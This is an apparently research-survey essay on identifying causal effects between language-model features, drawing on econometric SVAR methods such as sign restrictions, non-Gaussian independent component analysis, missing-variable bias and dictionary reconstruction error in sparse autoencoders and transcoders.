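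The total effect of f on g can have the opposite sign from the direct path, because the attention and the MLP of layer 9 also respond to f. If the direct path contributes +0.3 and the MLP −0.5, raising f lowers the input to g by 0.2. A sign derived from the direct path therefore restricts only that path, and imposing it on the total effect would repeat the mistake of confusing elasticities with entries of H.

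Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read such effects from weights without running the model on any text. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for the next token, to find which tokens the feature promotes. In the two Gemma-2 models they studied, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust" and "distrust". They tested the predictions by setting features to zero during real runs. Across 16 sets of tests on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 88% to 100% of pairs, removing such a feature changed its top token's score more than removing a control feature did.

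This is good evidence that the weights identify where a feature acts. It is weaker evidence about signs, because the test measured the size of the change but not its direction. The test also measured effects on tokens, so effects of one feature on another would need a separate test.

For attention, Liu and Deng calculate how a feature changes a position's query and how strongly later positions attend to that position. These quantities have no fixed sign, because whether a feature strengthens the attention between two positions depends on what the other position contains.

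Inhibition is certain at least in the model's output, because the next-token probabilities add up to 1. A feature that raises the score of one token and changes no other score must therefore lower the probability of every other token. The most convincing evidence of inhibition between features would be a patching experiment in which increasing one feature's activation decreased the other's.

Even one reliable sign can reveal a mistake. Suppose a regression of g on f gives a weight of 0.5, both features have variance 1, and patching has shown that f lowers g. The positive weight then can't be the effect of f. Shared causes must contribute a covariance of at least 0.5, and probably more. Knowing the sign would stop a researcher from drawing the arrow as excitatory, although the true effect could still be any negative number.

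### Mixed drivers and sparse graphs

A researcher might also use signs to identify what drives a group of features, much as Uhlig identified a policy shock. Imagine looking for a "contract" driver, defined as one that raises a feature for legal terms and lowers a feature for first-person pronouns. The question is how it affects a feature for dialogue. Suppose the true effects are these:

| Driver | Legal terms | First-person pronouns | Dialogue |
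|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Crime story | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Scientific style | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Crime story with scientific style | +0.8 | −0.5 | +1 |

The contract driver is the only one that satisfies the sign restrictions by itself, but a combination of the crime-story and scientific-style drivers also satisfies them, so the researcher might conclude that contracts promote dialogue. If crime stories are common in the corpus and contracts are rare, the Haar prior will make this mistake more likely, for the reason Wolf gives. A narrative restriction could help. The researcher could splice a contract into another document and require the contract driver to be large and positive at the first token after the join.

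Drawing and discarding will not scale to a full dictionary. When features are roughly uncorrelated, each additional sign condition on H halves the share of draws that pass, so 100 conditions would leave about one draw in 10³⁰. Baumeister and Hamilton recommend a method by Amir-Ahmadi and Drautzburg that avoids this waste by imposing the signs before drawing.

At this size, the Haar prior also contradicts what most researchers expect. With 3,072 uncorrelated features, it implies that a typical shock moves a typical feature by only about 0.018 standard deviations, so nearly every graph sampled from it would have an enormous number of weak arrows.

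Feature-graph methods usually choose a graph with a sparsity penalty instead, which can be just as arbitrary. In the two-variable example, the absolute values of the four entries of H sum to 2.37 at both ends of the range from 0.5 to 2, and to 2.73 at the 30° rotation in the middle. A penalty on that sum would therefore pick an effect of either 0.5 or 2, with no basis for choosing between them. A researcher who reports the median would get 1 from the same data and signs.

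Changing a variable's units can break such ties. If the penalty applies to the arrows, as it does for Song and colleagues, an arrow of 0.5 from variable 1 to variable 2 receives the same penalty as one of 0.5 in the other direction. Halving the size of variable 1's units changes the first arrow to 0.25 and the second to 1, so the penalty favors the first. The squared-error criterion that Meherab and colleagues rely on favors the second after the same change.

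A penalty on absolute values amounts to a prior that favours arrow strengths near zero. Baumeister and Hamilton's demand that researchers justify their priors applies to it as much as to the Haar prior. Sparsity may be a reasonable belief about how a network computes, but it needs evidence. A sparse graph does not provide that evidence, because the penalty would produce one even if the network's computation were not sparse.

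### Reporting the range of arrows

A researcher who imposes signs on a feature graph should report the lowest and highest value of each arrow across all the models that satisfy them. Random draws tend to miss these extremes when there are many features. For a single shock, an optimizer can search for them directly, because each response and each sign condition on H is a linear function of one column of the rotation matrix.

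These ranges will often be wide. Defenders of the Haar prior can reply that economists have only a few hundred observations, so uncertainty about the reduced form matters as well as the prior. Arias and colleagues accept that the prior could become an issue when there are enough data to ignore that uncertainty. Language-model researchers usually have that much data. With the 50 million tokens that Song and colleagues used, researchers can estimate the covariance between two common features almost exactly, so nearly all the spread in an arrow's value comes from the assumptions.

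It is also worth repeating the analysis under several priors, such as the Haar prior, a sparsity penalty, and a prior that centres each arrow on the effect calculated from the weights. In the two-variable example, a result like "positive, between 0.5 and 2" would hold under all three, but "about 1" would not. If the range for an arrow includes zero, different priors may give it different signs however much text the researcher collects, so the graph should show a link of unknown sign.

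## Using non-Gaussian shocks to find causal direction

Sign restrictions usually leave a range of possible effects. Non-Gaussian identification can narrow that range to a single value without restricting the effects. Economists who use it instead assume that the structural shocks are independent and that at most one has a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

Independence is a stronger condition than the zero correlation that every SVAR assumes. If two shocks are independent, knowing one gives no information about the other, not even about its likely size.

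### Why rotations show up in non-normal shocks

Suppose two independent coin tosses set two shocks to +1 or −1. A 45° rotation turns the shocks into their sum and difference, each divided by √2. When the tosses agree, the rotated shocks are ±1.41 and 0, and when they disagree, they are 0 and ±1.41. The rotated shocks are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so we cannot tell them from the true shocks by their covariance matrix. But they are not independent, because one is zero exactly when the other is not.

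Normal shocks don't help find causal direction. The joint density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on the distance from the origin, so any rotation leaves it unchanged and the variables independent. Darmois and Skitovich showed in 1953, as Montiel Olea and colleagues put it, that two non-trivial combinations of independent variables cannot be independent unless the variables are all normal. Comon (1994) used this to prove that when at most one shock is normal, only the true impact matrix H yields independent shocks, up to the order, sign and scale of its columns.

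For heavy-tailed shocks, the clue is in the squares. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for a Laplace distribution. If two independent shocks with variance 1 have excess kurtosis k_1 and k_2, rotating them by an angle θ gives them squares with covariance

(k_1 + k_2) sin²θ cos²θ

In the example with two forecast errors of correlation 0.5, the shocks under the two causal orders differ by a 30° rotation. Suppose variable 1 acts on variable 2 and the shocks are Laplace. The squares of the recovered shocks are uncorrelated if an economist puts variable 1 first but have a correlation of 0.29 if she puts variable 2 first, so she can tell the direction from the data. If the shocks were normal, the correlation would be zero under both orders.

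*A Generalized Method of Moments Estimator for Structural Vector Autoregressions* (Keweloh, 2018) explains the same result by counting equations. With two variables, the covariance matrix gives one equation too few. Independence adds two more, because the averages of e_1²e_2 and e_1e_2² must be zero. These averages are called coskewness, and the extra equations help only if the shocks are skewed. Fourth moments supply further equations.

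### From independent components to causal order

Independent component analysis (ICA) comes from signal processing, where engineers use it to separate sources when several sensors have each recorded a mixture of them. The usual algorithm first whitens the data, transforming them linearly so that the variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It then searches for the rotation that makes the components as non-normal as possible. This works because a mixture of independent variables is closer to normal than the variables themselves. For instance, rotating two independent Laplace shocks by 30° lowers the excess kurtosis of each component from 3 to about 1.9.

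ICA does not match shocks to variables. LiNGAM (Shimizu et al., 2006) does so by adding the assumption that the causal arrows form no loops. The 2023 review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* lists its other assumptions as linear effects, no hidden common causes, and independent non-normal noise. A later version, DirectLiNGAM (Shimizu, Inazumi et al., 2011), does not need ICA. It looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals from regressing the others on it, puts that variable first in the causal order, removes its influence from the others, and repeats. If the data follow the model exactly, it finds the right order in a fixed number of steps.

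VAR-LiNGAM extends this to time series. The analyst estimates the lag matrices by least squares and applies LiNGAM to the residuals.

Economists then showed that independent non-normal shocks identify the SVAR without ruling out causal loops (Lanne, Meitz and Saikkonen, *Identification and estimation of non-Gaussian structural vector autoregressions*, 2017; Gouriéroux, Monfort and Renne, 2017). Both papers estimate H by likelihood methods, which require choosing a shock distribution. In Keweloh's simulations, a wrong choice could make the estimates from Gouriéroux and colleagues' method much worse.

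If loops are allowed, the analyst also has to decide which shock belongs to which variable. In the −15° rotation of the earlier example, each variable acts on the other. If shock 1 belongs to variable 1, each variable raises the other by 0.27 per unit. If shock 1 belongs to variable 2, the same H implies direct effects of 3.73 per unit in each direction. An analyst might reject the second reading because feedback that strong would explode, but that argument relies on assumptions about the system rather than on the distribution of the shocks. Economists likewise need economic reasoning to label a column "monetary policy".

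### Shocks whose variances change

Rigobon (2003) used changes in the variances of shocks to identify their effects. Suppose variable 1 raises variable 2 by 0.5 per unit, and the variance of shock 1 later quadruples while that of shock 2 stays the same. The variance of variable 1 rises from 1 to 4, the covariance from 0.5 to 2, and the variance of variable 2 from 1 to 1.75. Only the regression that follows the correct causal order has a stable coefficient. Regressing variable 2 on variable 1 gives 0.5 in both periods, while regressing variable 1 on variable 2 gives 0.5 in the first period and 1.14 in the second.

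If S_a and S_b are the residual covariance matrices of the two periods, the columns of H are the eigenvectors of S_b S_a⁻¹. This identifies H only if the variances of the shocks change by different ratios. If both variances quadruple, S_b is four times S_a, and every rotation still fits.

The method requires H to stay the same while the variances change, but it doesn't require full independence. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest checking this by testing whether the eigenvectors remain constant over time. A researcher studying a language model could compare legal documents with computer code, since the variances of many features surely differ between them. But the effects among features may differ too, especially because the network is nonlinear. A third kind of text would provide a check.

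### When shocks share their volatility

Montiel Olea and colleagues object that non-Gaussian identification requires stronger assumptions about the shocks, as well as using more of the information in the data. In particular, independence rules out periods when all shocks tend to be large, such as the Covid-19 recession, and long calm periods when all are small.

Two shocks that share a scale factor can be uncorrelated even though their squares are correlated. Suppose z_1 and z_2 are independent standard normal variables, and both are multiplied by a factor τ that equals 1 or 3 with equal chance. The resulting shocks, τz_1 and τz_2, are uncorrelated. The average of τ² is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and the average of τ⁴ is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, so the squares of the shocks have covariance 41 − 5² = 16 and variance 3 × 41 − 5² = 98. The correlation between the squares is therefore 16/98, or about 0.16.

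Rotating z_1 and z_2 gives another pair of independent normal variables, so rotating the shocks leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Every rotation therefore fits equally well, and the H that the software returns depends on sampling noise. An economist might still expect the method to work, because each shock has an excess kurtosis of 1.9 and would easily fail a normality test in a large sample.

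The table shows the correlation between the squared shocks at different distances from the true rotation.

| Rotation from the true H | Laplace shocks | Normal shocks times τ | Laplace shocks times τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 15° | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 30° | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 45° | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

In the last column, the shocks are dependent at every rotation but least dependent at the true one, so a method that minimises dependence can still find H. *Persistence is not Independence* (Doan Nguyen and Bucciol, 2026) proves that no linear transformation removes the dependence caused by a shared scale. It also proves that the method still converges on the correct effect in one two-variable model with such a scale. So when the estimated shocks are dependent, the usual guarantee no longer holds, but the estimate may still be correct.

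Defenders of the method could argue that structural shocks are independent by definition, since any link between them would itself need a cause. Montiel Olea and colleagues find this reasonable but point out that the shocks must also enter the model additively. In the example, z_1, z_2 and τ are all independent, but τ multiplies the other two, which gives the products a shared volatility. This does not invalidate recursive orderings or sign restrictions, which need only uncorrelated shocks.

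Skewness offers a way around the problem. If z_1 and z_2 have mean zero and are independent of τ, the coskewness of the shocks is zero regardless of τ, so Keweloh's two coskewness equations still hold. They help identify the effects if z_1 and z_2 are skewed. *Identification and Estimation of Simultaneous Equation Models Using Higher-Order Cumulant Restrictions* (Jiang, 2025) shows that third-order information can identify the effects even when the shocks are correlated. This allows for omitted common causes and measurement error, provided that their distributions are symmetric. The shocks in an SVAR are supposed to be uncorrelated, and Jiang's method lets researchers test that assumption.

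### Independence tests on economic data

After estimating H, researchers can check whether the shocks are independent. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Qian, in the online appendix to *SVAR Identification From Higher Moments*, correlate the squares of the estimated shocks and take the root mean square of the correlations over all pairs. To find out how large this number would be by chance, they build artificial data sets by resampling each shock separately, then re-estimate the whole model on each one.

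They applied the test to American inflation, the output gap and a short-term interest rate. For 1985 to 2019 they rejected independence, with a statistic of 0.166 against a 5% critical value of 0.132. That statistic is almost the same as in the example where τ is 1 or 3. They also rejected independence for the sample starting in 1973, but not for the full sample starting in 1959, where the statistic was 0.054. A different test, by Davis and Ng, did not reject in any of the three periods, so with this few observations the result depends heavily on which test is used.

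Many applied studies report whether a causal arrow reappears when they resample the data. Doan Nguyen and Bucciol show that researchers also need to test whether the shocks are independent. They applied VAR-LiNGAM to annual data on profit, revenue, research spending and employment for 60 American firms. In eleven firms, the largest arrow reappeared reliably but the test rejected independence. In only nine firms was the arrow reliable and independence not rejected. Those nine results are still weak evidence, because in simulations with 50 observations the test detected moderate dependence only 18% of the time.

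The arrow also varied in direction, running from gross profit to revenue in 27 firms and from revenue to gross profit in 32. A real difference in causal order between firms is possible but hard to believe, because gross profit is by definition revenue minus costs.

### Shocks that are nearly normal

Non-normal shocks can still contain too little information to reveal the causal order. Suppose the shocks follow a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal. Under the wrong causal order, the squares in the two-variable example correlate at only 0.04. With 200 quarters of data, a correlation estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large to tell the two orders apart.

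Economists call this weak identification, and it can make ordinary confidence intervals badly misleading. Hoesch, Lee and Mesters (2024), in *Locally robust inference for non-Gaussian SVAR models*, developed intervals that remain valid however close the shocks are to normal. In a model of labour supply and demand, standard methods gave narrow intervals for the elasticities, but the robust intervals were wide. In a model of the oil market, the robust method gave useful bounds on the short-run supply elasticity. The method still requires independent shocks, so its intervals may not be valid if the shocks share a common volatility.

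Guay and Stevanovic (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Non-Gaussian SVARs*, stress that identification depends on the number of non-normal shocks, not the number of non-normal residuals. Each residual is a mixture of shocks, so a single strongly non-normal shock can make all the residuals non-normal even when two other shocks are normal and can be rotated without changing the fit. Testing the residuals for normality therefore does not establish whether the shocks are identified. When only some shocks are non-normal, their columns of H are identified, and researchers can use conventional restrictions to identify the remaining columns.

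Junare (2026), in *Two Gaussians, Too Many*, proposes a test for this failure. The analyst re-estimates H on many resampled data sets and checks whether the estimates follow a normal distribution, as they should if at most one shock is normal. With two normal shocks, the estimates of the affected columns bunch around two different values. Applying the test entry by entry shows which columns fail, at least in large samples. Junare also simulated a normal shock alongside a nearly normal one and found that the usual check on residuals flagged a problem less often as the sample grew, although the model was still poorly identified.

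Some economists do not require the shocks to be independent. In *Higher-order Moment Inequality Restrictions for SVARs*, Andrade, Ferroni and Melosi (2025) add one condition to Uhlig's sign restrictions, that monetary policy shocks have tails of at least a certain heaviness. They measure heaviness with percentiles because a few outliers can distort an ordinary kurtosis estimate. With this condition, they found a statistically significant fall in output after a monetary tightening, whereas the response was not significant under the sign restrictions alone.

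Requiring the policy shock to have a minimum excess kurtosis helps because the mixtures of demand and supply shocks that Wolf found could be mistaken for policy shocks are closer to normal than the individual shocks. But this depends on the policy shock having unusually heavy tails. If all three shocks in Wolf's three-equation economy are Laplace, the mixture has an excess kurtosis of about 2.5 and the true policy shock has 3, so both would satisfy a minimum of 2.

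### Non-normality in language-model activations

Weak identification is much less of a worry with language models. With a million tokens, the standard error of a correlation falls from 0.07 to about 0.001 if the tokens are independent. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, and heavy tails add noise, but even a correlation of 0.04 between squares should still be easy to detect.

Activations are also strongly non-normal in certain directions. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran ICA on one million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Random directions had excess kurtosis near zero, SAE directions had more, and ICA directions had the most. A GPT-2 Small component that responds to the word "after" had an excess kurtosis of 298. Annotators gave confident labels to 127 of 150 randomly chosen components.

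In an earlier comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that ICA components fitted to about 4 million residual-stream activations were less interpretable than SAE features. Liu and Han attribute such results partly to standard ICA software, which often fails to converge on activations. They improved convergence by dividing each activation vector by its length. On a million GPT-2 activations, this raised the number of layers that met the strict convergence test from 2 to 8 out of 12.

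They divided each vector by its length to limit the influence of a few very long vectors, but this also helps with the shared-volatility problem. If one factor multiplies all 768 entries of a vector, dividing by the length removes it, so the heavy tails that Liu and Han found after this step must have another source. This is good evidence that activations are not like the worst case above, in which all the non-normality comes from a shared scale. However, the division would not remove a factor that affects only some features, such as those for legal language.

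These results don't show that the components are independent. Liu and Han tested whether people could interpret the components and whether they were useful for classifying and editing activations, and dependent components can also be interpretable and useful. ICA also returns at most as many components as the activations have dimensions, so it cannot replace a dictionary of 3,072 features for a 768-dimensional model.

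### Related topics and dependent components

The clearest measurements of dependence come from word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, ran ICA on 300-dimensional embeddings and, for each pair of components, averaged the product of their squares. If the components are independent and have variance 1, this average is 1. In the example with the common factor τ, it is 41/25 = 1.64.

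| Components | Average product of squares |
|---|---|
| DNA and acids | 2.32 |
| Greece and gods | 2.00 |
| Food and beer | 1.93 |
| Food and scholars | 0.99 |

The three related pairs are more dependent than the shocks in the shared-volatility example, but Oyama and colleagues chose them from the strongly dependent pairs, so they are not typical of all 300 components. Still, components with related meanings do tend to be more dependent. When Oyama's team asked GPT-4o mini which of two components was more closely related to a third, it picked the most dependent one 69% of the time and a weakly dependent one 27% of the time. Much of the dependence comes from words such as "ribose", which belong to both DNA and acids.

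This is a problem for feature graphs, because researchers most want to draw arrows between related features, and independence is least plausible for those pairs. Activations in context may behave differently from fixed embeddings, but they show signs of the same pattern. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* discards features that often activate in unrelated contexts and still finds groups that activate together across layers.

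A shared topic can even produce a consistent causal arrow between two features that have no effect on each other. Suppose 10% of tokens come from legal documents. Among those tokens, an "appeal" feature is on for 5% and a "court" feature for 20%, independently of each other, and both are off in all other tokens. Over the whole corpus, the two features have a correlation of 0.09. The squares of the two estimated shocks correlate at 0.075 if a researcher puts "appeal" first in the causal order, and at 0.088 if "court" comes first. A method that minimises this dependence will draw an arrow from "appeal" to "court", and with enough text it will do so in nearly every resample.

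In this example, the direction depends only on which feature is rarer, and the coskewness equations give the same answer. If two features are either on or off, are positively correlated, and are each on less than half the time, coskewness always points from the rarer feature to the more common one, whatever caused the correlation. Real SAE features vary in strength when they are on, so frequency is not the only influence, but many are off at the great majority of tokens. Skewness protects against a shared scale only if the shocks keep a mean of zero as the scale changes, and a topic that turns features on also changes their means.

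The network's deterministic computation causes further trouble, because the "shock" to a feature is only what the fitted equation fails to explain. If the equation fits two features poorly in similar contexts, both will have large errors at the same tokens. In Song and colleagues' model of Pythia, a linear encoder calculates 3,072 features from 768 numbers, so the 3,072 shocks cannot all vary independently.

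### Checking the squares before reading an arrow

Anyone who uses non-Gaussian identification on features should therefore examine the estimated shocks before interpreting the graph. The basic check is to square the shocks and correlate the squares for every pair of features. To see how much correlation would arise by chance, a researcher can shift one feature's series by a few thousand tokens relative to the other's. This breaks the link between the two features but preserves each one's persistence along the text, which shuffling individual tokens would destroy. In a simulated chemical plant that Doan Nguyen and Bucciol studied, shuffling points individually produced a range of chance values about thirty times narrower than shuffling in blocks. A range that narrow would make harmless fluctuations look like strong dependence.

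A list of significant correlations would be of little use here. The 3,072 features form about 4.7 million pairs, so a 5% test would flag about 236,000 of them even if all the shocks were independent. With millions of tokens, the test would also detect trivial departures from independence. For large samples, Doan Nguyen and Bucciol recommend reporting how large the correlations are, because their size does not grow with the amount of data.

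No single cut-off works, though. The correlation between squares was 0.16 in the example where the data contain no information about direction, but only 0.075 in the legal example, where the arrow is just as meaningless. Refitting each arrow in the opposite direction and comparing the two correlations is more informative. With independent Laplace shocks, the correlation is zero one way and 0.29 the other. In the legal example, the two values are close, at 0.075 and 0.088.

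The evidence for an arrow is good only when the dependence nearly vanishes in one direction and is much larger in the other. A gap between the two correlations is not enough if both are clearly above zero. If "appeal" were on for 1% of legal tokens and "court" for 50%, the correlations would be about 0.03 and 0.07, and an arrow inferred from that gap would still be false. Even when the squares are uncorrelated in one direction, the variables may not be independent, and checking coskewness as well takes little extra work.

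When a pair of features fails the test, the researcher can divide activations by their length and refit, or fit the model separately to each kind of document, such as legal text or code. In the legal example, fitting separately removes the arrow, because the two features are uncorrelated within legal text. If the dependence remains, the graph should show a link without a direction.

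## Missing variables and unrecoverable shocks

In the legal example, the arrow from "appeal" to "court" came from the document's topic, a variable that the model did not include. Researchers use causal orders, sign restrictions and tests of independence to choose among explanations built from the recorded variables. If an important cause is missing, all of these explanations may be wrong. A well-known case arose when economists estimated the effect of interest rates on prices.

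### The price puzzle

Many SVARs of the American economy show prices rising, not falling, after a surprise rise in the interest rate, which economists call the price puzzle. Jacobson and colleagues found that temporal aggregation may contribute to it, but the standard explanation, which Sims suggested in 1992, is missing information. A central bank watches far more than the three or four series in a small model. When it sees inflation coming, it raises the rate, and the rise looks like a surprise in a model that lacks this information. Some of the inflation still occurs, and in the model it appears to be an effect of the higher rate.

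Suppose the unexpected part of the rate is r = 0.8n + m, where n is inflation news with variance 1 and m is the true policy shock, with variance 0.36. Inflation in the next period is n − 0.5r plus unrelated noise. The variance of r is 1 and its covariance with n is 0.8, so a regression of inflation on r gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, while the true effect is −0.5. An economist who puts inflation first has the causal order right, because the rate has no effect on inflation within the period, but still gets the wrong sign.

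The usual remedy is to add commodity prices, which react quickly to inflation news. Hanson (2004), in *The price puzzle reconsidered*, notes that many models regularly produce the puzzle without them. In the example, if commodity prices equal n plus independent noise with a quarter of n's variance, the estimate changes from 0.3 to −0.17, which removes the puzzle but is only a third of the true effect. If the noise has the same variance as n, the estimate is still positive, at 0.09. An economist who adds variables until the sign looks right therefore has little reason to trust the size of the estimate.

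Hanson also doubted the explanation. If commodity prices remove the puzzle because they help the central bank forecast inflation, other indicators that forecast inflation well should remove it too. He tried several dozen and found little relation between how well an indicator forecasts inflation and how well it removes the puzzle. The puzzle appeared mainly in 1959–1979, and in those years neither commodity prices nor most other indicators removed it. He suggested that changes in how the central bank set rates might be involved.

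This weakens the case for commodity prices more than the case for missing information. A control has to track the news that the bank acted on, and a series can forecast inflation well without doing so. But it does mean that nobody can claim commodity prices are the missing variable.

### Adding factors from many series

In 2005, Bernanke, Boivin and Eliasz, in *Measuring the Effects of Monetary Policy*, tried to supply the missing information in bulk. Their factor-augmented vector autoregression (FAVAR) summarizes a large collection of series, X_t, with a short list of factors, F_t:

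X_t = ΛF_t + Γr_t + noise

Here r_t is the policy interest rate, and Λ and Γ hold the weights of each series on the factors and the rate. The economist fits a vector autoregression to F_t and r_t together, then uses Λ and Γ to work out how any series in X_t responds to a policy shock. Bernanke and colleagues found that the extra information was important for identifying the effects of monetary policy. The economist also doesn't need to pick one series to stand for a broad concept like "real activity", a choice Bernanke and colleagues call partly arbitrary.

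The factors are also arbitrary because ΛF_t equals (ΛR′)(RF_t) for any rotation matrix R, so rotated factors fit the data equally well. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to call one factor "real activity" and draw a causal arrow from it, but not when the factors serve only as controls, because regressing the interest rate on them leaves the same residual after any rotation.

### Invertibility

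A model is invertible if its structural shocks can be recovered exactly from present and past values of the observed variables. Researchers assume this when they write an SVAR's forecast errors as u_t = H e_t with as many shocks as variables. The assumption fails if more shocks than variables drive the data. It can also fail when people learn about a shock before it shows up clearly in the data. In Wolf's example, a central bank credibly promises to raise its rate next period. Interest rates and inflation at first move in the same direction, as they would after an ordinary demand shock. An economist has reason to suspect a policy announcement only when the promised rise arrives and the two diverge.

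Wolf measures how close a model is to invertible by the R² from regressing the true shock on present and past observed variables. Nobody can run this regression on a real economy, because the true shock is unobserved, but he could calculate the R² in his model economies.

The R² limits how closely any identification method can recover a shock. An SVAR's estimated shock is a combination of present and past observed variables, scaled to variance 1. Its weight on the true shock equals its correlation with that shock, which can't exceed the best prediction's correlation, the square root of R². In the Smets-Wouters model, with output, inflation and the interest rate observed, the R² for the policy shock is 0.87, so the weight can be at most 0.93. At that maximum, 13% of the estimated shock's variance comes from other shocks, past or present. Using only four lags barely changes the R².

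An R² of 0.87 is surprisingly high. The R²s of all the shocks in a model cannot add up to more than the number of observed variables, so with seven shocks and three variables they average at most 0.43. Policy shocks do better because, unusually, they move inflation and the interest rate in opposite directions. The other six shocks can then average at most about 0.35.

Wolf proves that there is always some SVAR that reaches the bound, though a particular method may fall well short of it. Sign restrictions, for example, fall well short when they accept mixtures of other shocks. Using more informative variables can raise the bound, but using a longer sample can't.

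The earlier example with f = a + u and g = a + v has three sources and two variables. The R² for each source is 2/3, so no analysis of f and g alone can produce a shock whose correlation with a, u or v exceeds 0.82. Language-model researchers have an advantage here because they can run Wolf's regression for any candidate cause that the network computes. For example, they could regress the output of an attention head in layer 7 on the features in their graph. A low R² would mean that those features cannot recover the head's contribution, whatever identification method they use.

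### What a dictionary leaves out

An SAE or transcoder never reconstructs its target perfectly. The standard measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a normalized error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached an error of 27% on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, with 32,768 features per layer.

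The errors vary by layer. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed ten active features in every layer, the unexplained share was under 4% in the last layer but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Doubling the number of features in the dictionary cut the error by only about 11%. If that trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested, halving the error would take roughly 76 times as many features.

A dictionary can also split one concept across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Each relevant feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries had narrower features. In a fitted graph, one strong arrow to the general concept could become a dozen weak arrows, which a sparsity penalty might delete. When a dictionary merges concepts instead, as with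 the Pythia feature that stands for both formal words and document tags, one node has the arrows of both.

Sometimes a specific feature takes over part of a general one. This feature absorption can produce false inhibition. Suppose one feature is active for New York and another for all other American cities. In a list of American cities, each is on exactly when the other is off, so the New York feature will appear to suppress the other in a regression, even though the network may represent New York as an American city like any other.

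### A false arrow from a missing parent

Suppose a network computes at layer 7 whether a text is a recipe. This variable, a, affects a feature f at layer 8 that represents units of weight and a feature g at layer 9 that represents instructions such as "stir". As before, f = a + u and g = a + v, where a, u and v are independent and each has variance 0.5. Feature f has no effect on g.

The false weight of f on g is again 0.5 with no control for a, and zero with complete control. Suppose a layer-7 dictionary misses a share s of a's variance, and the missing part is uncorrelated with the captured part. After the regression removes the captured part, f and g have a covariance of 0.5s, and f has a variance of 0.5s + 0.5. The false weight is therefore s/(1 + s).

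| Share of a missed | Dictionary with a similar overall error | False weight of f on g |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None, a has no feature at all | 0.50 |
| 40% | Zhuo and colleagues, hardest layers | 0.29 |
| 27% | Zhuo and colleagues, average | 0.21 |
| 21.7% | Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku | 0.18 |
| 11.5% | Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | 0.10 |

A false weight of 0.10 is easily large enough to appear in a feature graph, and with millions of tokens it would be highly statistically significant. The published errors are also averages over everything the model does, so a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens adds almost nothing to them, even if the dictionary misses it completely.

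Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the same problem for claims about a model's refusals. Activations at some layer may accurately predict whether the model will refuse a request, but an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both those activations and the refusal.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues explicitly represent the unexplained part in their attribution graphs, which describe how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. The nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active CLT features and the possible outputs. To build a graph, they replace the MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstruction, keep the attention patterns fixed, and calculate each arrow's strength from the weights and the activation of its source. At every layer and token position, they add an error node that supplies whatever the reconstruction missed,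 so the activations and outputs match the original model's exactly.

In the recipe example, this avoids the false arrow between f and g because the weights contain no path from f to g. If the missing recipe information came from an MLP, an error node would have arrows to both f and g.

But error nodes have no incoming arrows. If the model computed from the prompt that the text was a recipe, the graph would still show no source for that information. The same missing concept can also leave errors at several layers. The graph treats these errors as separate starting points, even if the earlier ones caused the later ones.

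Ameisen and colleagues measure how much a graph depends on error nodes by taking the absolute values of the arrows' weights, scaling those entering each node to sum to 1, and multiplying along every path to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

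| Graph | Replacement | Completeness | Influence starting at error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, CLT, one example prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 | 39% |
| Ameisen and colleagues, separate transcoder per layer, same prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 | 63% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CLT, average of 100 prompts | 0.62 | 0.90 | 38% |

The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 90% of the input at each step came from features or tokens, only 59% of the influence along a five-step path would trace back to the prompt. Separate transcoders need longer paths, which helps explain why their replacement score is so much lower even though their completeness is nearly the same.

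On some prompts, error nodes hide almost all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features got their input. This is a concern for using such graphs on unusual inputs, which a dictionary is most likely to reconstruct badly.

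### Different dictionaries from different seeds

Suppose a researcher trains the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) twice on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights. If the SAE were recovering features that already exist in the activations, the two learned dictionaries of features should match.

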